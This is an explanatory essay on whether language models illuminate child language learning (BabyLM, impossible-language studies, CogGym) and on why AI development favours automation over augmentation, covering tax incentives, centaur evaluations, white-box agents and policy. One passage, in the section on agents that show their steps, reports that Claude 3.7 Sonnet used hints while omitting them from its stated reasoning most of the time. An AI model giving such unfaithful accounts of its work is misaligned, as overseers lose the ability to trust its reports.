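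A machine with no inborn grammar could test whether a learner must have one. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald describe two experiments on turning statements into questions. In 2018, Tom McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained on this task learned a rule based on word order, as Chomsky would have expected. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same sentences but trained networks to predict every word of the statement as well as the question. These networks learned the rule based on phrases, so the sentences contained enough evidence for the right kind of learner to find it without a built-in grammar.

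The BabyLM contest tests this on a larger scale. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, about 40% of which come from speech to children or texts written for children. One test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "The keys to the car are here" and "The keys to the car is here". The best entries have done so in over 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A learner can therefore pick up much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

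The models learn under somewhat different conditions from a child. They receive neatly written words, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound, and some entrants went through the same text many times. The models also miss some constructions that every adult knows. Frank found that children's word learning speeds up with age while language models' does not, though inborn grammar need not be the reason.

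### Languages that nobody could speak

No known language places its word for "not" according to whether the sentence has an odd or even number of words. Linguists call a language with such rules "impossible", and many think children couldn't learn one in the normal way. If language models learn impossible languages as easily as English, they presumably learn differently from children.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small language models on ordinary English and on altered versions in which, for example, the words were in random order or a marker had to appear a fixed number of words after the verb. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the study, report that all the altered versions were harder to learn than English. Bowers replies in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the difficult versions were difficult because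 they were more complex or more random. Shuffled words are hard for any learner, so a model's difficulty with them doesn't show that it shares a child's expectations. He thinks the models' success with some impossible languages is enough to rule them out as models of how people learn.

Later experiments contradict this. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compared English with a version that used the odd-or-even rule for negation and one that reversed whole sentences. Its scores imply that the model gave the right next token a typical probability of about 44% in English, 20% with the odd-or-even rule and 16% in reverse. These differences are big, but the researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

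*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method of Kallini and colleagues to other languages and found that models learned each language about as easily as its impossible versions, and sometimes learned an impossible version more easily. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for larger, pretrained models. On balance, language models seem to find some unnatural rules harder, but they don't draw the line between possible and impossible languages where linguists do.

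### The case for ignoring language models

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, consider language models "useless for linguistics". They describe human language as a system in the mind that builds nested structures of thought, which people may or may not put into words, whereas a language model works out probabilities from strings of words. Children need very little evidence to learn a language, and at some stages they use structures that the adults around them never use. Models need huge amounts of text and don't go through such stages. They also cite brain scans in which activity in a network involving Broca's area, an important language region, decreased only when people dealt with rules impossible in human language.

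In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald accept that language models can't replace linguistic theory. But they reject the inference that a model trained only on strings must represent only strings. A child hears only sounds, yet nobody concludes that the child knows only about sounds. Researchers have found representations of phrase structure inside language models and shown that altering them changes what the model writes.

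They also point out that in one of the brain-scan studies, which taught people real and impossible rules of Italian, the participants learned both kinds about equally fast and well. If people can learn impossible rules, it is odd to reject language models for being able to learn them too. That is a good reply about adults solving a puzzle in a laboratory, but it doesn't show what an infant would do, and the participants' brains responded differently to the two kinds of rule.

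Bolhuis and colleagues make a strong case against treating a chatbot as a model of a child, but their point about the huge amounts of text chatbots are trained on doesn't apply to BabyLM. A machine can also show that a task is possible without inborn grammar even if it doesn't learn the way a child does.

### What a proof of possibility can show

Some theories hold that people can do something only because they have a certain mental ingredient. A single system that does the same thing without that ingredient proves that the ingredient isn't necessary, but people may still use it, just as birds use feathers to fly even though aeroplanes don't need them.

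An AI system that is unlike people can be more useful for testing whether some knowledge has to be inborn. If engineers gave a machine the grammar that linguists believe is inborn, and it learned English, the result would show that such a grammar is enough, but not whether it is needed. A general-purpose network is a better test of whether it is needed because nobody built the grammar in. The amount of training does have to be human-like, since a model that had read a trillion words would be weak evidence about what a child can learn from a hundred million.

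It can be hard to tell whether a system really lacks the ingredient. In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that general intelligence requires manipulating symbols. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that nobody designed language models to do this, yet the models solve mathematical problems in steps that resemble reasoning with symbols. Researchers have also found representations inside the models that act like symbols. So engineers don't have to build symbols in, but Newell and Simon may still be right that intelligence requires them. Similarly, if a network develops phrase structure while learning English, that is evidence against the view that phrase structure must be inborn, and some evidence that a speaker needs it.

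Futrell and Mahowald hope language models can provide more than counterexamples. They compare linguists studying these models to dolphin scientists who come across sharks. Dolphins find prey by echoes and sharks can find it by electrical signals, so the scientists would learn which parts of hunting depend on the method and which don't. Language models, for instance, learn more easily when words that help to predict each other are close together, and human languages tend to keep such words close. This gives psychologists a hypothesis to test, but only experiments on people can show whether children learn in the same way.

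### Do more capable models resemble people more?

The largest comparison of behaviour found that language models become more like people as they improve, whereas the studies of vision and reading suggest that machines stop becoming more like people, or become less like them. For this comparison, *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments test common sense, such as judgements about how much someone is to blame for an accident or what another person believes.

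For each question, the researchers compared the average answer from people with the average of ten answers from the model. They measured agreement by *R*², the square of the correlation, which is 1 if the model's answers rise and fall exactly in step with people's. To see how high a score was realistic, they also compared one half of the participants with the other.

| Form of the experiment | Best model | Half of the people against the other half |
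|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models agreed with people more in all three forms. But their agreement with people improved much more slowly than their performance on mathematics and coding tests, and the best models still fell well short of people. Unreliable experiments don't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new answers agreed with the original ones at 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

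Wu and colleagues also considered whether the models differed from people because they performed better. Only 11 of the experiments reported how often people were right. People averaged 79% on these and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Gemini resembled people more on the experiments where it did better relative to them. But the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that people do almost as well as possible, so CogGym can't show much about what happens when a machine outperforms people.

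Arithmetic helps to reconcile these results. If people are right on a share *h* of yes-or-no questions and a machine on a share *a*, they can give the same answer on at most 1 − |*a* − *h*| of them. If people are right 80% of the time, a machine that is right 60% of the time can agree with them on at most 80% of the questions. As the machine improves to 80%, the limit rises to 100%, but if it then gets everything right, the limit falls back to 80%, because it no longer makes any of their mistakes. Machines are already far better than people at predicting the next word. Questions about blame have no correct answer, so a machine can't become more accurate than people on them and agree with people less as a result.

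The limit sets only how close the match could be. The networks trained on people's marks predicted brain activity better without losing accuracy, so what a system learns from matters as well as how capable it is. A language model that stopped training after two billion tokens may be better for studying how people read than one trained on more, though a company would have little reason to sell it.

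## Why do developers still aim to match people, and could the aim be changed?

A company that sells AI has several reasons to make it as capable as a person, but little reason to make it a better model of the mind. Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, managers and governments all face incentives to replace people's work instead of extending it. Most of these incentives concern how capable a machine is, and have little to do with whether it behaves like a person or works like one internally.

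### Why researchers start from human skills

A human skill makes a convenient research target because people prove that the task can be done. Brynjolfsson notes that professors need new, useful and achievable projects for their graduate students, and it is hard to know whether a task nobody has done is achievable. If people can climb stairs or read handwriting, a machine can do it at least in principle, and somebody probably wants it done. Philosophers supplied more targets by listing things they said computers would never do, such as playing chess or writing poems.

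Human performance also gives developers a ready-made scale. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. A program can mark a fixed list of questions in minutes and repeat the test for every new version. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Someone who passes a law exam can probably handle related legal work, but a model with the same score may not be able to. The score is therefore a less reliable guide to a model's abilities than to a person's, though it remains an easy way to show progress.

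### Why companies replace one task at a time

A program that takes over an existing task is easier to evaluate than a redesign of the work. Suppose an insurer pays people to copy details from claim forms into a database. A manager can give half the forms to a program and compare errors and costs within a week. Redesigning how the company handles claims might be worth far more, but it would involve several departments, take longer and have no obvious comparison. Brynjolfsson adds that labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and that many investors prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

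Augmentation also takes more training. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that companies may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible "human capital" for every dollar they spend on machine learning. A company keeps its software, but a trained worker can take those skills to a competitor. Each company therefore has a reason to train too little, even if companies as a whole would gain from training more.

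Owners can even profit from automation that makes a firm less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that this can happen when workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on them. Suppose a firm creates $100 of value and pays $50 of it to such workers. If a machine reduces the total to $90 but lets the firm cut their pay to $30, the owners' share rises from $50 to $60. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target tasks where workers earn such a premium.

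### Does US tax law favour machines?

Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit. One employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody. At 2026 federal rates, each company owes $210 million in corporate tax, and if the first company's workers are all single and earn $100,000 each, their wages bring in about $15 million more in payroll tax and $13 million in income tax. The government therefore collects about 14% more from the first company and its workers than from the second company.

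This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The companies make the same profit after paying wages, so the first created at least $100 million more in value, and the extra tax applies to that additional value.

A better comparison is between a worker and a machine doing the same task. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. If we treat these rates as additions to the price, a task that costs $100 before tax costs $125.50 with a worker and $105 with a machine. A machine that cost $119 before tax would cost $124.95 after tax, so it would still be cheaper than the worker even though it used more resources.

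Those rates come from a 2020 paper by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, but later changes in the law haven't closed the gap. In 2025 Congress restored "100% expensing", which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. The deductible share had fallen to 40%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The same law made the 2017 cuts in personal tax rates permanent, so the top rates Brynjolfsson gave for 2021 (37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains) still apply.

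But tax probably explains only a small part of the focus on automation. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 change cut the cost of using business assets by 2.3%, enough to raise investment by about 1.4%. Companies could already deduct wages immediately, and expensing lets them do the same for machines. The remaining difference in tax treatment comes mainly from payroll and income taxes, which apply to wages but not to machines.

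A tax break can also favour capital over labour without favouring automation over augmentation. Batchelder (2026) argues in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense* that expensing permanently privileges capital, while the Tax Foundation says it helps businesses grow and hire. They could both be right, because a company gets the same deduction for software that replaces a clerk as for software that helps a nurse. Faler (2026) reports in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* that spending on chips and data centres is a big reason corporate tax payments are falling while profits soar. The tax breaks for that spending subsidise AI of every kind.

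### General intelligence as a goal

Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an "ideological vision" in computer science that treats AGI as the highest possible pursuit. They quote OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which defines the goal only by level of ability. In a July 2026 essay, reposted in Chinese by Huxiu as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), Acemoglu adds that technology leaders tend to underrate human skills.

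Ideology and money are hard to separate as motives, since a company that could sell a substitute for most paid work would have an enormous market whatever its founders believed. But researchers had this goal before there was a market for it. Brynjolfsson quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Nilsson wanted researchers to pursue this "strong AI", and used "weak AI" for machines that help people. Brynjolfsson suspects that the names alone drew talented researchers towards automation.

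Developers also have practical reasons for aiming to match people. Brynjolfsson accepts that a general system can cope with problems its designers didn't foresee, where a specialised one often fails. Developers can also spread the cost of one training run over thousands of uses. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He had in mind AI that does nearly everything biologists do, including planning and directing experiments, so that no step would hold up the rest. Autonomy matters for the same reason, because if a person has to approve each step, the work goes no faster than that person can read.

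This case is strongest where someone can easily check the result. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a machine working by itself has to be nearly flawless, while a tool for an expert doesn't. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor without making the diagnosis.

### Testing people and AI together

If cheap tests of machines working alone encourage developers to replace people, different tests might encourage other aims. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. (These are unrelated to the model called Centaur.) The test's designers specify who takes part, what the person and the system can each see and do, and how to score the result. They may also publish transcripts so that others can learn what good teams do.

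The project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a formula from economics. A team's performance with model *i* is

*Y* = *fᵢ*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the amount of computing the model may use and *L* is the minutes of human time. Setting *L* to 0 gives the AI's score alone, and setting *K* to 0 gives the person's. The table shows invented scores for two models.

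| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | What the person adds to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 75 | 76 | 1 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 80 | 20 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank A first, but a team test would rank B first. Developers competing on the team test would therefore have a reason to build systems that explain things clearly or ask good questions.

But a team test doesn't always favour augmentation. If a later version of A scored 90 both alone and with a person, it would top both rankings even though the person added nothing. Judges could instead rank models by the last column, but then a developer could move up by making its AI worse at working alone. Measuring how much people still contribute doesn't make their contribution valuable.

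The more practical objection is cost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest keeping it down with three tiers of testing:

1. Researchers test the AI alone, as they do now, to screen for basic ability.
2. They test it with simulated people, so that they can try out many designs quickly.
3. They test it with real people when a system is close to release, or when nobody has yet measured how well teams do in a new field.

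For a first trial, they propose having programmers fix real bugs in open-source software. Some would work alone and others with AI, either live or by handing over tasks and checking the results later. The AI would also work alone. Researchers would measure speed, quality, how often people wrongly accepted or rejected the AI's advice, and whether they had become better at solving problems without it. The last measure would help detect whether a system raises output while its users forget how to do the work.

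The second tier depends on simulated people who behave like real ones. Kulveit and colleagues admit that today's versions probably show too little of people's biases, tiredness and emotions, and the behaviour Centaur generated similarly fell short of matching people's. So a developer who wants to augment people may need AI that is human-like in its behaviour to test the product on.

Results from real people also go out of date quickly. By the time of METR's second trial, for example, many programmers refused to do half their work without AI. People differ in how well they use AI, so a model may look better just because its testers were more practised. Larger samples and standard platforms would help with this. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, for example, used data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI.

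Developers already pay to test human-AI teams when they are worried about misuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that testing whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon is one such test. In 2024 OpenAI had 100 people attempt planning tasks for such a weapon, half of them with help from GPT-4. Cost alone therefore does not explain why tests of useful teamwork are rarer.

Few organisations have adopted anything like the proposals for ordinary work. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own tests were still in preparation in November 2026. Anthropic publishes the share of Claude conversations it classifies as augmentation, but this measures how people use the model, not how well they do with it. One of Amazon's laboratories describes an aim, but not yet a measure, in Amazon's *The modern productivity paradox*, where it says it builds agents "not to outthink humans, but to work with us".

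*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the freelance marketplace Upwork, turned 322 jobs that clients had paid for into a test. Expert freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 requirements and graded the work against them. The method covers work by AI with human help as well as by AI alone. The jobs are simple and have a fixed price. Upwork makes its money from people's freelance work, so it has a financial interest in keeping people involved.

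### Agents that show their steps

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, want to change the systems as well as the tests. They think automation takes up too much of AI research, though they don't oppose it. Among other things, they propose "white-box agents", which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties with their answers. An accountant who gets only a $4 million valuation for a shop has to accept the figure or start again. If the agent also shows that it assumed sales would grow by 10% a year, the accountant can change that to 3%.

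Unger and Narayanan ask us to imagine that open-source software had never existed, and that coding agents had learned to produce only finished programs in machine code. Programmers could not have read or edited those programs, so the agents would have replaced them instead of making them more capable. Actual coding agents write source code that people can correct, because they learned from public records of how programmers build and revise software. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public records, so someone would have to collect them.

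But the same records can be used to train AI that replaces the workers. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies such as Mercor and Meta are already gathering records of how people work to automate that work. Software development is among the occupations where young people's employment has suffered since 2022, so even readable code doesn't guarantee that programmers keep their jobs.

An agent's account of its steps may also be untrue. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. White-box agents would therefore be most useful where a person can check the intermediate product, such as a spreadsheet or a list of sources, rather than trust the agent's description of its steps.

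Unger and Narayanan also want agents fast enough for conversation. They compare today's slower systems to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question. A fast agent that worked through recognisable steps would behave more like a person than current agents do. This would make it easier to work with, without necessarily making it a better replacement for a person.

### What governments could do

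Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies. The most promising ones use money that governments already spend. In 2023, public insurance paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Governments could ask for tools that help nurses and teachers do more, and could have public insurance pay for care by nurse practitioners who use them. A 2009 law set a precedent by rewarding hospitals for adopting electronic records. The share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But many doctors complain that those systems added hours of typing, so getting a technology adopted doesn't ensure that it helps the staff.

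Acemoglu and colleagues would also give workers more control over AI trained on their expertise. In the call-centre study, the assistant was trained on examples from the best agents, but it helped their colleagues much more than it helped them. Paying such people would be fairer and would encourage others to develop skills worth copying. But it would also make helpful assistants more expensive to build, and it is hard to tell how much one person's chats contributed to a model trained on chats from thousands of people.

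Other proposals could either discourage or encourage automation. Stricter competition law might free start-ups from having to build whatever the largest AI companies want to buy, but the new competitors might also sell automation. Looser licensing rules would let nurses with good tools take on some of doctors' work, which would help nurses at some cost to doctors. Research grants could pay for studies of teamwork, but the federal government spent only roughly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which is small compared with what companies spend.

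Officials would struggle to pick the right systems in advance. Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that the distinction between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but "trickier in practice". He therefore prefers broad measures, such as support for training and more equal taxes on labour and capital, to rules about particular technologies. Roll Call's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (2026) describes a different approach under discussion in Washington, where Senator Elizabeth Warren and other progressives have suggested taxing AI tokens or the energy that data centres use. Either tax would raise the cost of AI that helps a nurse as well as AI that replaces a clerk.

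The US patent office is the clearest example of a government using AI to help its own experts. In 2021 it began adding AI to the software that examiners use to search for earlier inventions. An examiner can mark a relevant document and ask for similar ones, even if those use different words. By June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had tried at least one AI feature. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call these tools pro-worker, but say that if examiners only do the same work faster, the office may need fewer of them.

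### Would competition lead to full automation anyway?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI agents, argued in 2025 that full automation is inevitable. They think AI that needs no people will eventually outcompete AI that assists people, and that countries that hold back will fall behind. The workshop example gives this view some support. Most of the gain there came from automating the last few tasks, so a company that still needs a person for one step may lose to a company that doesn't.

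Acemoglu and colleagues answer that AGI is probably distant and that it would be foolish to plan as if it were certain. They wrote this in February 2026, and the mathematical results of the following months make their confidence harder to share. But success in mathematics may not extend to work like teaching, because a computer can check a proof and there is no comparable way to check whether a teacher has understood why a child is stuck.

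The disagreement is partly about timing. A hospital that expects to need nurses for another twenty years has time to recover the cost of training them to use an AI assistant, but it might not train them if it expected machines to replace them in two. Policies to encourage augmentation therefore have the best chance in work that machines are unlikely to take over completely for some time, especially where governments pay for the work. Health care and teaching meet both conditions better than software does, yet much of the effort to build AI agents has gone into software.
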